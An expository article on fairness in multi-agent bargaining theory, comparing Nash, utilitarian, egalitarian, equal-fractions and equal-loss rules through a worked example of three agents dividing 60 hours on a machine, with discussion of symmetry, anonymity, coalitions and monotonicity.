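# Fairness in Bargaining Among Several Agents: Equal Treatment, Total Welfare, Equal Gains, and When a Solution Is Unfair

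## The bargaining problem and an example with several answers

In economics and philosophy, a bargaining problem is a situation in which two or more agents can all gain by agreeing, but there are several possible agreements and the agents rank them differently. For example, a union and a firm may bargain over wages, or two states over tariffs. The subject is part of both game theory, which studies how rational agents act when the result depends on what all of them do, and welfare economics, which judges how good or just a distribution is. The mathematician John Nash gave the problem its modern form in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He reduced a negotiation to what two parties could reach together and what each would have without a deal, and argued that these facts and a few assumptions determine which agreement rational bargainers should expect. Other economists kept his description of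 the problem but proposed different answers. Each answer favours somebody, so choosing between them is largely a dispute about fairness.

### Sixty hours on a machine

Three agents, A, B and C, can have a machine for 60 hours, but it runs only if all three agree on how to divide the time. An hour is worth 6 to A, 3 to B and 2 to C, no matter how many hours the agent already has. Without an agreement, all three get 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economics and Economic Justice* (2004) points out that with more than two parties, a subgroup might strike a deal of its own, which leads into the wider theory of cooperative games. Requiring everyone's consent keeps this example simple by ruling out such deals.

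If A gets *a* hours, B gets *b* and C gets *c*, their utilities are 6*a*, 3*b* and 2*c*, and the hours can add up to at most 60. The feasible set contains all the combinations of utilities that the agents could reach by agreeing, which here form a solid with corners at (0, 0, 0), (360, 0, 0), (0, 180, 0) and (0, 0, 120). The disagreement point is the utility each agent gets if they reach no agreement, here (0, 0, 0). Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, points out that an agreement needs everybody's consent, while any single agent can bring about the disagreement point by refusing.

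Economists usually also let the agents agree on lotteries, so a couple who cannot choose between the park and the cinema can toss a coin. Lotteries add nothing new in the machine example. A coin toss for all 60 hours is worth 180 to A and 90 to B on average, the same as giving each of them 30 hours.

An agent's gain is its utility under an agreement minus its utility at the disagreement point. The subtraction usually matters, though it makes no difference when the disagreement point is zero. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can swap belongings. Bill starts with goods worth 12 to him, and Jack with goods worth 6 to him. In Nash's solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill's goods are then worth 24 to him and Jack's are worth 11 to him, so their gains are 12 and 5.

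An agent's ideal gain is the most it could gain from any agreement that leaves nobody below the disagreement point. In the machine example, the ideal gain is 360 for A, 180 for B and 120 for C. Each agent would need all the hours to reach it, so no two agents can reach theirs together. A bargaining rule is a function that picks one outcome for every bargaining problem. Economists call it a bargaining solution, which is slightly misleading because a rule can be bad.

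Nearly everyone requires a rule to be efficient. An outcome is efficient, or Pareto-efficient, if no feasible change makes one agent better off without making another worse off. Weak efficiency requires only that no feasible change makes everyone better off. In the machine example the two tests are equivalent, because the agents can always split an idle hour three ways. The tests differ if, say, C can use no more than 10 hours. Hours of 20-20-10 then leave 10 hours idle that would help A or B, so the split is inefficient. It is still weakly efficient, because no change could make C better off.

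In the original example, every split that uses all 60 hours is efficient, because giving one agent more time leaves less for another. There are infinitely many such splits. Three of them show how much reasonable proposals can differ.

| Hours (A-B-C) | Gain of A | Gain of B | Gain of C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-0-0 | 360 | 0 | 0 | 360 |
| 20-20-20 | 120 | 60 | 40 | 220 |
| 10-20-30 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 180 |

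Someone who wants the machine to produce the most total benefit will propose 60-0-0. Moving an hour from C to A raises its value from 2 to 6, and the total is largest when A has all the hours. B and C then get exactly what they would have had without a deal.

An advantage of the 20-20-20 split is that nobody needs to know what an hour is worth to anyone. It also gives each agent a third of its ideal gain. But A gains three times as much as C, which will bother anyone who cares more about benefits than about hours.

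That person will prefer 10-20-30, where everyone gains 60. But C, who gains the least from each hour, then gets the most hours, and the total gain is half the maximum possible.

### What the numbers measure

Two of these proposals require comparing A's numbers with C's, and whether that comparison is justified depends on where the numbers come from.

Nash took his notion of utility from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who built it out of preferences over gambles. Suppose a Mr Smith can compare any two prospects, which might include a Buick, a Cadillac, and a coin toss between them. Suppose also that his rankings have no cycles or sudden jumps, and that he does not mind if part of a gamble is replaced with something he likes equally well. Then there is a function *u* that gives every prospect a number, its utility, which is higher for prospects he prefers. The utility of a gamble is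 the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, so a gamble that yields X with probability *p* and Y otherwise has utility *p* · *u*(X) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(Y).

A does not care whether it gets 30 hours on the machine for certain or an even chance of 60 hours or none, so the utility of 30 hours must lie exactly halfway between the utility of none and the utility of 60. A's choices do not determine whether the top of the scale is 360, 60, or a million, or whether the bottom is zero. If *u* describes A's preferences, then *au* + *b* describes them equally well for any positive *a* and any *b*. Adding *b* moves the zero and multiplying by *a* changes the unit, as when converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

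Comparisons between differences in one person's utility still hold after the change of scale. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* gives the example of a drinker for whom milk scores 4, coffee 8 and tea 10. The step from coffee to tea is half as large as the step from milk to coffee on any scale that fits this drinker's preferences. We can't conclude that coffee is twice as good as milk, because a different zero would give a different ratio. The game theorist Ken Binmore (1988) notes in *Social Contract II* that a deal has higher utility because people prefer it, not the other way around.

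Setting the zero at the disagreement point, as Nash did, fixes *b*, but each agent's unit is still arbitrary. Scale invariance requires that the chosen agreement not change when one agent's utility is measured in other units. Kıbrıs illustrates it with the European Union and a candidate country that bargain over a tariff *t* between 0 and 1. The Union's utility is 1 − *t*, the candidate's is *t*, and both get 0 if the talks fail. Nash's rule, which maximises the product of the gains, picks a tariff of 1/2. Doubling all the Union's utilities leaves the tariff at 1/2, but replacing the candidate's *t* by its square root lowers it to 1/3. This does not violate scale invariance, because the square root represents different preferences, those of a candidate that dislikes risk.

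Changing the units of utility changes the results in the machine example. Suppose we measure A's utility in units six times as large, B's in units three times as large and C's in units twice as large. An hour is then worth 1 to each agent, though their preferences are the same as before. The split with equal gains changes from 10-20-30 to 20-20-20. Every split that uses all the hours now has a total of 60, so maximising the total no longer favours giving everything to A. A rule that equalises gains or maximises their sum is therefore not scale invariant. It requires an interpersonal comparison, a judgement that one agent's utility, or change in utility, is larger than another's. Both of these rules require comparisons of changes, such as the judgement that an hour adds three times as much to A's utility as to C's. Other principles, such as priority for whoever is worst off overall, require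 comparisons of levels.

In Nash's example, Bill's gain of 12 can't be compared with Jack's gain of 5. Nash warned that the scales of the two utility functions are arbitrary, so one could multiply Jack's numbers by ten and have him gain 50. If the numbers are instead the sums of money each man would pay for each object, Nash's solution changes. The men make the trades with the largest total gain and use cash to divide it equally. Bill gives up only the book, worth 2 to him, for the pen, the toy and the knife, together worth 20 to him. That leaves him 18 better off and Jack no better off than before, so Bill pays Jack 9, and each man gains 9.

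Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, traces the same divide through the whole literature. On one view, utilities are von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers that can't be compared between people. On the other, they express willingness to pay on a common scale. He argues that adding or equalising utilities makes sense only on the second view. Money is convenient as a common scale but debatable, since a rich agent will pay more than a poor agent for the same relief. Shapley (1967), in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, distinguished comparisons that aim at efficiency, meaning the largest total payoff, from comparisons that aim to share the profit equitably. In the machine example, the first aim leads to 60-0-0 and the second to 10-20-30.

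Some economists have denied that different people's utilities can be compared. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Kenneth Arrow held that such comparison "has no meaning", while Amartya Sen replied that someone who ranks social alternatives for a whole society may need comparable information about welfare. A more moderate position is that these comparisons have true answers that are very hard to find. Mariotti, in *Fair Bargains*, imagines an arbitrator between a trumpeter and a drummer who disturb each other. If the arbitrator knew that being able to play increased the trumpeter's utility by twice as much as the drummer's, that ought to affect how long each may play, but in practice the arbitrator doesn't have such a figure.

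In the machine example, all three proposals remain open if 6, 3 and 2 are measured on the same scale. If they are merely convenient numbers for each agent, the arguments for 60-0-0 and 10-20-30 lose their basis, but the argument from equal hours still holds.

### Outcomes, rules and positions

C may complain that the outcome is unfair. Under 60-0-0, A gets everything and C gets nothing, and C can object to this split without knowing how it came about.

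A complaint of unfairness may concern the rule rather than the outcome. If A alone decides who gets the hours, B and C have a grievance even in a week when A chooses 20-20-20. A fair rule can also produce an unequal outcome. Nash allowed that a fair bargain might be an agreement to draw lots, after which only one person benefits. The loser of a fair draw can regret the outcome without having a grievance about the rule.

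Or C may object to the disagreement point. Suppose A holds the key and could run the machine for 40 hours without the others' agreement. The disagreement point moves to (240, 0, 0), only 20 hours remain to bargain over, and the ideal gains shrink to 120, 60 and 40. A will now reject 20-20-20 and 10-20-30, which give it only 120 and 60. Even if a rule divides the remaining 20 hours impartially, B and C can still ask why A should have the key. Changing the rule for sharing gains would not resolve that objection, because the rule takes the disagreement point as given.

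A lopsided feasible set may reflect unequal bargaining positions, or equal positions and unequal utility functions, and its shape does not show which. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) makes this point for two players. In the example, A's corner at 360 and C's at 120 could mean that A has some hold over the machine. As the example was first described, the difference means only that A values an hour more, or that someone wrote A's utility in smaller units.

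### Prediction and arbitration

Kıbrıs distinguishes two ways to read a bargaining rule. As a description, it states what the bargainers will end up with, and can be tested against real negotiations. As a prescription, it is an arbitrator's advice, and is judged by whether the agreements it recommends are desirable. The split 60-0-0 makes sense as advice from an arbitrator who cares only about the total, but it seems a poor prediction, because B and C can each block the deal and get nothing for accepting it. If A is patient and the others are desperate, 50-5-5 might be an excellent forecast that no arbitrator would recommend.

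The same axiom can suit both readings for different reasons. Efficiency is plausible as a prediction because rational agents will not pass up available gains, and as advice because waste helps nobody. Symmetry requires equal gains when swapping the agents leaves the problem unchanged. An arbitrator might adopt it as a principle of equal treatment, but Nash justified it in 1950 on the ground that the two bargainers are equally skilled. His paper shifts between the two readings. It defines a solution as the satisfaction each individual "should expect to get" and a few pages later describes the same point as representing "fair bargains".

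Binmore thinks the fair-arbitration reading is a mistake. In his view, the proper way to solve a bargaining problem is to write the negotiation down as a game, with its offers, refusals and threats, and look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each is a best reply to the others. Doing this for every negotiation is laborious, so Nash's axioms offer a shortcut by listing properties one would expect the equilibrium outcome to have. If the equilibrium outcome of a particular negotiation lacks those properties, the rule is wrong for that negotiation. For Binmore, "the only issue is whether the result is accurate", not whether anyone likes it.

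He also argues directly against the ethical reading. Ethical decisions, he holds, require comparing the units of different people's utilities, and Nash's axioms exclude such comparisons because, under scale invariance, the choice cannot depend on them. He concludes that the Nash rule has no merit as an ethical concept. In the machine example, the objection that A's 120 is too much beside C's 40 assumes that both numbers are on the same scale. A scale-invariant rule selects the same outcome whether or not they are, so it cannot take that objection into account.

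The argument is strong against anyone who thinks Nash's axioms fully define fairness. It is weaker against an arbitrator who must decide without the comparisons. Arbitrators are often in this position, and the stakes can be large. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, reports that the international division of the American Arbitration Association handled over ten thousand cases in 2022, with claims of nearly 16 billion dollars. Peitler considers reading Nash's axioms as desirable traits in such an arbitrator, although he rejects Nash's rule for other reasons. He takes fairness to mean that the arbitrator gives every party equal consideration, which does not require equal expected outcomes.

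Mariotti concedes Binmore's point about the axioms but still defends the rule. His arbitrator believes that the comparisons have true answers but cannot discover them, and wants a decision that would not prove unjust if they became known. Scale invariance then reflects the arbitrator's ignorance and does not imply that the comparisons are meaningless or unimportant.

The Institute for New Economic Thinking disputes the premise that Nash's rule avoids all comparison between people. When two parties divide a cake, the rule settles where the last sliver adds the same percentage to each party's total gain, so each party's share depends partly on how quickly further cake loses its value to the other. Binmore could correctly answer that this does not compare units of utility, which is the kind of comparison he says ethics needs. But anyone who recommends the rule as fair should still explain why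 that feature of people's preferences should count.

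## Equal treatment of the agents

People who disagree about comparing one person's utility with another's can still agree that a bargaining rule should not favour agent A just for being A. Symmetry, equal treatment of equals and anonymity are all versions of this requirement. They differ in how many bargaining problems they cover, and a biased rule can satisfy the weaker ones.

### What each condition requires

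Symmetry applies only to problems in which the agents are interchangeable. Suppose an hour on the machine is worth 3 to each agent. Exchanging any two agents leaves the feasible set and the disagreement point unchanged, so symmetry requires that all three gain equally. An efficient rule also uses all the hours, so the only possible division is 20-20-20.

Equal treatment of equals applies whenever two agents are interchangeable, even if the others are not. *A solution for bargaining problems with coalition structure* (Bergantiños, Casas-Méndez and colleagues, 2007) defines two agents as interchangeable if they have the same utility at the disagreement point and if swapping their payoffs in any feasible outcome always yields another feasible outcome. Suppose an hour is worth 6 to A, 6 to B and 2 to C. A and B are interchangeable, so they must gain equally. C differs from both, so the problem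 as a whole is not symmetric and the symmetry condition does not apply.

Anonymity applies to every bargaining problem and requires that if the agents exchange places, their payoffs change places in the same way. Formally, F(π*S*, π*d*) = πF(*S*, *d*), where F is the rule, *S* the feasible set, *d* the disagreement point and π any reordering of the agents. A rule that gives A all 60 hours when an hour is worth 6, 3 and 2 to A, B and C must therefore give B all 60 when the values are 3, 6 and 2.

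Anonymity implies equal treatment of equals. Exchanging A and B in the 6-6-2 problem yields the same problem, so a rule that picks one outcome must pick the same one. But anonymity also requires A and B to swap payoffs, and both can be true only if their payoffs were equal. Equal treatment of equals does not imply anonymity. For example, a rule could divide the hours equally whenever any two agents value them alike, and otherwise give everything to A. This rule treats interchangeable agents equally, but it gives A all the hours in the 6-3-2 problem both before and after A and B exchange values. Symmetry is weaker than equal treatment of equals. It allows a rule that gives A everything unless all three agents value the hours alike, so B gets nothing in the 6-6-2 problem despite being in the same position as A.

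With the original values of 6, 3 and 2, no two agents are interchangeable, so neither symmetry nor equal treatment of equals directly constrains the split. Nash, however, counted a feasible set as symmetric if some choice of utility scales makes it so. The machine problem meets this definition because utilities can be rescaled so that an hour is worth 1 to every agent. Symmetry and efficiency then require a 20-20-20 split, and scale invariance requires the same split in the original units. Someone who thinks that 6, 3 and 2 lie on a common scale can accept symmetry and still reject this argument, because it depends on scale invariance.

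### Impartial rules that disagree

The main bargaining rules are all anonymous, since none of their definitions mentions an agent by name. The utilitarian rule picks the agreement with the largest sum of utilities, and the Nash rule picks the one with the largest product of gains. The egalitarian rule gives everyone the largest feasible equal gain. The equal-fractions rule gives every agent the same fraction of its ideal gain and makes that fraction as large as feasible. The table gives the hours of A, B and C for different values of an hour.

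| Rule | Values 6, 3, 2 | Values 2, 3, 6 | Values 3, 3, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 60-0-0 | 0-0-60 | any split of the 60 hours |
| Egalitarian | 10-20-30 | 30-20-10 | 20-20-20 |
| Equal-fractions | 20-20-20 | 20-20-20 | 20-20-20 |
| Nash | 20-20-20 | 20-20-20 | 20-20-20 |

If A and C swap values, they also swap hours under every rule. When an hour is worth 3 to everyone, the utilitarian rule produces a tie, since each hour adds 3 to the total whoever receives it. The rule is then impartial only if the tie-break is, for example if it divides the hours equally. With that tie-break, all four rules agree about the symmetric problem. They disagree when the agents differ. Equal treatment excludes the rule "A decides", but it gives no basis for choosing between 60-0-0 and 10-20-30.

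Equal treatment also does not guarantee equal results, just as a fair draw of lots does not. The utilitarian rule gives C nothing because C gets the least out of an hour, and it would give A nothing if A were in that position. C can call this a bad reason, but the rule is not biased towards any particular agent. Some economists apply impartiality to outcomes instead of rules, as in Suppes–Sen dominance, where one outcome beats another if it is better for everyone after the agents exchange positions.

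### Equal in what respect?

Before an arbitrator can apply equal treatment, somebody has to decide which agents are equals. Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984), in *On Dividing Justly*, consider two people who must divide a bundle of goods ω. A mechanism D gives the first person D(θ₁, θ₂, ω), where θ₁ and θ₂ describe the two people, and the second person gets the rest. They call D symmetric if

D(θ₁, θ₂, ω) + D(θ₂, θ₁, ω) = ω.

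Each person's share doesn't depend on who is listed first, which is anonymity for two people. If both have the same description θ, the equation becomes 2D(θ, θ, ω) = ω, so each gets half.

The strength of this principle depends on what θ contains. If θ described a person completely, the principle would protect only people who are identical in every respect, which is hardly anyone. Yaari and Bar-Hillel prefer to include only the traits that could justify a departure from equal division. Two people are then equals if the differences between them don't matter for the decision at hand. In the philosophical literature they found six kinds of trait that might matter: needs; tastes, or the capacity to enjoy goods; beliefs; endowments; effort, productivity or contribution; and rights or legitimate claims. They left out merit and desert because those words come close to meaning "whatever justifies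 a departure from equality".

The principle excludes almost nothing until someone chooses which traits count. An arbitrator who always gives all the hours to the tallest agent treats equals equally, as long as height is part of the description. If the arbitrator breaks ties fairly, this rule also satisfies the equation above, because exchanging two agents' heights exchanges their shares. Height is no reason to get more hours, but that cannot be derived from the equation.

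In bargaining theory, as Kıbrıs notes, two problems with the same feasible payoffs and the same disagreement point get the same solution, so no other traits of the agents count. Suppose an hour is worth 3 to both B and C, but C has spent a month repairing the machine. B and C are interchangeable in the bargaining problem, so equal treatment requires that they gain equally. Someone who thinks that effort counts will deny that they are equals. Yaari and Bar-Hillel's experiments also suggest that people consider more than payoffs, since they divided the same fruit differently depending on whether the numbers described needs or tastes.

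### Schelling's case against assuming symmetry

Nash first justified symmetry by saying that the bargainers are equally skilled. This makes symmetry an assumption about particular people, and it fails whenever one of them negotiates better. *Two-Person Bargaining*, an experimental test of the axioms, calls symmetry the "fairness" axiom and finds it hard to dispute in the abstract, but warns that differences in ability and initial power obscure it in actual bargaining.

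In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1950) derived a solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation. In the version he published in 1953, he withdrew the appeal to bargaining skill. He argued that skill makes no difference between fully rational bargainers who know each other's utilities, because they cannot mislead each other. Symmetry now meant that the only differences between players that matter are those in the mathematical description of the game, such as their utilities and available strategies.

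Schelling (1980), in an essay first published in 1959, denied that rationality requires symmetry. Suppose two players, each with utility proportional to dollars, can have 100 dollars as soon as they agree on a division, and they readily agree on 80 for A and 20 for B. B expects A to demand 80 and knows that A expects to get it. A knows that B is ready to accept 20. Every expectation is correct, and Schelling could find no error in either player's reasoning. Making symmetry part of the definition of rationality would assume the conclusion.

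The economist John Harsanyi had defended symmetry by arguing that a rational bargainer will not expect a rational opponent to concede more than he himself would under similar conditions. Schelling found two separate assumptions in this argument. The first is that rational players can all recognise some outcome as the solution, and the second is that mathematical symmetry identifies it. The players who chose 80-20 recognised a common solution by some means other than symmetry.

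According to Schelling, players need a clue to coordinate on one of the 9,999 ways to divide 100 dollars to the nearest cent. The equal split stands out because it is symmetric, and Schelling accepted that symmetry may be the only clue in a game without any context. But "A 80, B 20" written on a blackboard, or news that two earlier players had divided their money that way, could serve just as well. How often symmetry prevails over other clues is therefore an empirical question.

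He also objected to models in which both sides always have identical moves. In a race between runners who know they are equally fast, every race ends in a tie, so nobody has a reason to run. These bargaining models similarly leave out the commitments and threats that decide many negotiations. Suppose the room has a turnstile that lets a player out but not back in, while the player's last offer stands. A player who makes an offer in their own favour and leaves first forces the other to accept it or get nothing. If a coin toss decided who started nearer the turnstile, the procedure would treat the players alike, but the outcome would still be lopsided.

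Schelling's argument seriously weakens symmetry as a prediction, but weakens it much less as advice, because an arbitrator does not have to guess what the players expect of each other. A blackboard is not a good enough reason for an arbitrator to award A 80 dollars. Sometimes there is a better reason, for instance if A speaks for four people and B only for himself.

### Unequal weights

A weighted rule gives some agents more influence than others. The weighted Nash rule raises each agent's gain to a power, the agent's weight, before multiplying the gains together. In the machine example it maximises

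(6*a*)^*w*_A · (3*b*)^*w*_B · (2*c*)^*w*_C,

where the weights add up to 1. At the maximum, moving a little time from one agent to another no longer raises the product, which means that *w*_A/*a* = *w*_B/*b* = *w*_C/*c*. Each agent's share of the hours thus equals its weight, and weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 lead to 30-15-15.

Other rules have weighted versions too. If A's weight in the egalitarian rule is twice that of each other agent, A must gain twice as much as each of them. A, B and C then gain about 103, 51 and 51 from about 17, 17 and 26 hours. A small change in weights can have a much larger effect on the utilitarian rule. If C's utility has double weight, an hour for C adds 4 to the weighted sum, compared with 6 for A, and A still gets all 60 hours. If C's utility has four times the weight, an hour for C adds 8, and C gets all 60 hours.

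Weights assigned to agents by name violate anonymity. They usually violate symmetry as well, since A would get half the hours even if an hour were worth the same to everyone. If a weight depends on a trait instead, anyone else with that trait would get the same weight, so the rule can be impartial in Yaari and Bar-Hillel's sense, provided the trait ought to count. Patience or strong nerves may justify a larger weight for A when forecasting the negotiations, but neither is an obvious reason for an arbitrator to award A more time.

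The case for unequal weights is stronger when one delegate speaks for many people. Suppose C represents four people who will divide C's hours equally, while A and B represent only themselves. Under the ordinary Nash rule, A and B get 20 hours each, and each person C represents gets 5. Weighting the delegates 1:1:4 changes the split to 10-10-40, which gives every person 10 hours.

### Who counts as one agent?

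Bargaining theory takes the list of agents as given, although the result can depend heavily on that list. Suppose three agents must divide a pie, and each cares only about its own share. Any efficient and symmetric rule gives them a third each. If two of them merge into one bargainer, symmetry gives each of the two remaining parties half. The merged pair's share falls from 2/3 to 1/2, or from 1/3 to 1/4 per member, and the outsider gains 1/6 of the pie. Harsanyi described this effect in 1977, and economists call it the Harsanyi paradox or the joint-bargaining paradox. It is surprising because people often form unions and alliances to bargain better.

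The effect occurs under more than one rule. In *Nash bargaining solution with coalitions and the joint bargaining paradox*, Chae and Heidhues proposed a rule that treats a coalition as a single institutional player whose preferences combine those of its members. Bergantiños and colleagues describe this as a weighted Nash rule in which each member of a group of size *c* has a weight proportional to 1/*c*. If there are *p* groups, each member of such a group gets 1/(*pc*) of a pie. They also proved that five other rules for agents in groups, designed for more general games, reduce to this one in bargaining problems. In the machine example, if B and C merge, the split changes from 20-20-20 to 30-15-15, and A's gain rises from 120 to 180.

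*The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions* (Vidal-Puga, 2005) attributes the loss to the merged agents sharing a single turn to propose, when each had its own before. In the model, each group settles on a proposal by one of its members, and one group's proposal is then chosen at random for the others to accept or reject. If it is rejected, the bargaining starts again with probability ρ. Otherwise the proposing group leaves, and in the pie example everyone gets nothing.

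The pair's share follows from a short calculation. Let *q* be the chance that the pair's proposal comes up, and *s* the share that the pair expects overall, so that the outsider expects 1 − *s*. When the pair proposes, it needs to offer the outsider only ρ(1 − *s*), which is what the outsider would expect after a rejection. When the outsider proposes, the pair likewise gets ρ*s*. Therefore

*s* = *q*[1 − ρ(1 − *s*)] + (1 − *q*)ρ*s*,

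which simplifies to *s* = *q*. The pair's expected share equals its chance of making the proposal. If both groups have the same chance, the pair gets 1/2. Vidal-Puga makes the chance proportional to the size of the group, which restores the pair's 2/3.

In *Bargaining among Groups*, Chae and Moulin (2004) derive a family of rules in which the bargaining power of a group of size *c* is proportional to *c*^α, for some α of at least 0. If the parties divide the pie in proportion to their power, a pair facing one other agent gets 1/2 when α is 0, 2/3 when α is 1 and 4/5 when α is 2. Merging hurts the pair if α is below 1 and helps it if α is above 1. An α below 1 also rewards a firm for sending two subsidiaries to the table as separate parties. Only α = 1 removes both the incentive to merge and the incentive to split.

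Merging can benefit players even without such a correction if subgroups can achieve something by themselves. Vidal-Puga discusses a three-player example in which players 1 and 2 can produce something without player 3. If they can produce 5/2 together, merging raises each of their shares from 39/32 to 40/32 under the Owen value, a standard method of sharing gains among players in groups. If poor information reduces their joint product to 2, merging lowers each share from 109/96 to 108/96. If each group's chance to propose were proportional to its size, merging would instead raise each share to 112/96.

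Whether the main rules avoid the paradox depends partly on how one measures the merged pair's utility. The Nash and equal-fractions rules are scale invariant, so they give the pair half of the pie on any scale. The egalitarian rule also gives the pair half if its utility is its total share. If the pair's utility is what each member gets, the egalitarian rule gives each member and the outsider a third, as before the merger. The utilitarian rule avoids the paradox if the pair's utility is the sum of its members' utilities. In the machine example, A still gets all 60 hours after B and C merge, because the largest total is the same whoever does the bargaining. The egalitarian and utilitarian rules use a common scale, which can reflect how many people share a gain, while scale-invariant rules ignore that information.

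A related difficulty is how to count agents who want exactly the same thing. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, studies compromises between agents who are too far apart to communicate but might cooperate because they reason in similar ways. His model has many players and assigns each a type, which represents the player's values and circumstances. He assumes anonymity, meaning that beliefs, utilities and strategies depend only on types. But this assumption does not settle whether a million players with the same values should count as one party or as a million.

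Suppose one agent wants to spend a budget on project X and two agents want to spend it on project Y. If Y gets a share *y* of the budget, each of its supporters gains *y* and the supporter of X gains 1 − *y*. The Nash rule maximises (1 − *y*) · *y* · *y* and gives Y two thirds of the budget. If Y's supporters count as one agent, the rule maximises (1 − *y*) · *y* and gives Y half. Duplicating an agent thus has the same effect as doubling its weight. The utilitarian rule is more sensitive to duplication. When Y's supporters count as two agents, it maximises (1 − *y*) + 2*y* and gives Y the whole budget.

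The egalitarian and equal-fractions rules give Y half of the budget no matter how many supporters it has. That is an advantage if someone has invented extra supporters to gain influence, but it is harder to defend if a million people really do want Y and only one wants X.

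## Egalitarian rules: equal gains, the worst-off and equal fractions

A rule can treat the agents impartially and still give one of them everything, as the utilitarian rule does in the machine example. An arbitrator who finds that unfair can ask for more equal results, but must first decide what to equalize. It could be the agents' gains, the fraction of its ideal gain that each agent gets, or the amount by which each falls short of that ideal. These choices lead to very different divisions of the hours.

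### Four rules applied to the machine

The egalitarian rule gives everyone the largest feasible equal gain. Kalai (1977) derived it from axioms in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*. To gain *g*, A needs *g*/6 hours, B needs *g*/3 and C needs *g*/2, which add up to *g* hours. With 60 hours available, everyone gains 60.

The leximin rule makes the smallest gain as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. It also gives everyone 60 here, because an agent could gain more only by taking hours from another agent, who would then gain less than 60. The egalitarian and leximin rules differ only when somebody can gain more without anyone else gaining less.

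Howard Raiffa proposed the equal-fractions rule for two agents in 1953, and Kalai and Smorodinsky derived it from axioms in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975). Each agent needs 60*t* hours to get a fraction *t* of its ideal gain. With 60 hours to divide among three agents, *t* is 1/3, so the gains are 120, 60 and 40.

The equal-loss rule, which the economist Youngsub Chun studied in 1988, makes every agent fall short of its ideal gain by the same amount *L*, with *L* as small as possible. The gains are then 360 − *L*, 180 − *L* and 120 − *L*, which together require 180 − *L* hours. Only 60 hours are available, so *L* is 120 and C gains nothing.

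| Rule | What it equalises | Hours (A-B-C) | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | gains | 10-20-30 | 60, 60, 60 |
| Leximin | gains, unless a larger gain costs nobody anything | 10-20-30 | 60, 60, 60 |
| Equal-fractions | fractions of the ideal gain | 20-20-20 | 120, 60, 40 |
| Equal-loss | shortfalls from the ideal gain | 40-20-0 | 240, 60, 0 |

Only the equal-fractions rule needs no interpersonal comparisons, because a change of units multiplies an agent's gain and its ideal gain by the same number. Leximin requires slightly less comparison than the egalitarian and equal-loss rules, since it is enough to know which of two utilities is larger, not by how much (Moulin 2002, *Cardinal Welfarism*).

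Rules that compare utilities also give agents a reason to misreport them. Moulin notes that an agent facing an egalitarian arbitrator does better by understating how much it enjoys things. If C pretends that an hour is worth 1 instead of 2, the egalitarian rule gives C 40 hours instead of 30. C's true utility rises from 60 to 80, while A's and B's fall from 60 to 40.

### Equal gains are not equal welfare

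The egalitarian rule gives agents equal gains regardless of how well off they were before they met. Suppose A, B and C start with welfare levels of 300, 100 and 0, measured on the same scale as their gains from the machine. Gains of 60 each bring them to 360, 160 and 60, so A is still 300 ahead of C.

The philosopher John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that social and economic inequalities should benefit the worst-off as much as possible. This principle, known as maximin, concerns people's absolute position and not how much they improve on a disagreement point, although people often associate equal gains with Rawls. An arbitrator who applied leximin to final welfare would give C 56 hours, B 4 and A none. B and C would then both reach 112, while A would stay at 300.

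The case for looking only at gains is that the agents are dividing the proceeds of one joint project, which needs everyone's consent. *Monotonic Solutions to General Cooperative Games* (Samet and Kalai, 1985) describes the idea as equal compensation for cooperating. On this view, C's poverty may give C a claim on A or on the state, but it doesn't make C's consent to the machine deal worth more than A's. The argument is much weaker if A is rich because of an earlier injustice to C.

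### Why new options should hurt nobody

Kalai's main axiom, monotonicity, requires that nobody's gain should fall when new agreements become possible and the disagreement point does not change. This is attractive as a fairness condition because no agent is made worse off when the group can do more. It also removes a reason for agents to hide opportunities from each other.

Vartiainen (2012), in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, shows how monotonicity, combined with symmetry and weak efficiency, leads to equal gains. In the machine example, if nobody may gain more than 60, the feasible set is a cube with its far corner at (60, 60, 60). The three agents are interchangeable in this problem, so symmetry requires equal gains, and weak efficiency requires that they be 60. When the limit is removed, monotonicity requires that each agent still gain at least 60. Three gains of 60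 use up all the hours, so nobody can gain more.

Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule needs only a restricted form of monotonicity, under which no agent loses when new agreements leave everybody's ideal gain unchanged. With two agents, the equal-fractions rule is the only one that satisfies this condition together with efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance. The proof resembles the one for equal gains. Choose units in which both ideal gains are 1, and let *t* be the largest fraction that both agents can get. First consider only the outcomes (1, 0), (0, 1) and (*t*, *t*), their mixtures, and anything worse. This problem is symmetric, so both agents get *t*. Adding the other agreements doesn't change the ideal gains, so neither agent may get less than *t*. Both must then get exactly *t*, because neither can get more without the other getting less.

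The two kinds of monotonicity can lead to different results. Suppose A and B can carry out a plan worth 60 to each. They then discover a second plan, worth 120 to A and nothing to B, and can draw lots between the plans. The egalitarian rule still gives each of them 60. The equal-fractions rule now requires A to gain twice as much as B, because A's ideal gain has doubled. It chooses the first plan with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, so A gains 80 on average and B gains 40.

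B thus loses a third of its gain because of a plan that is useless to B. If B had discovered the plan, B would have had good reason to keep it secret. A defender of equal fractions can reply that A now gives up a better alternative by settling for the first plan. That may improve A's bargaining position, but it is not clear why B should owe A anything for it.

Full monotonicity requires giving up scale invariance. Vartiainen considers the axiom too strong because he finds a rule that depends on the units of utility hard to justify as an account of how people behave. This objection matters more when the rule is used to predict behavior than when it is used by an arbitrator who can compare utilities between agents.

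Kalai also used an axiom that lets the agents negotiate in stages without affecting the final outcome. They can solve a smaller problem first and treat its solution as the disagreement point for the rest. For example, they can divide 30 of the hours today, for a gain of 30 each, and the other 30 tomorrow, for another 30 each.

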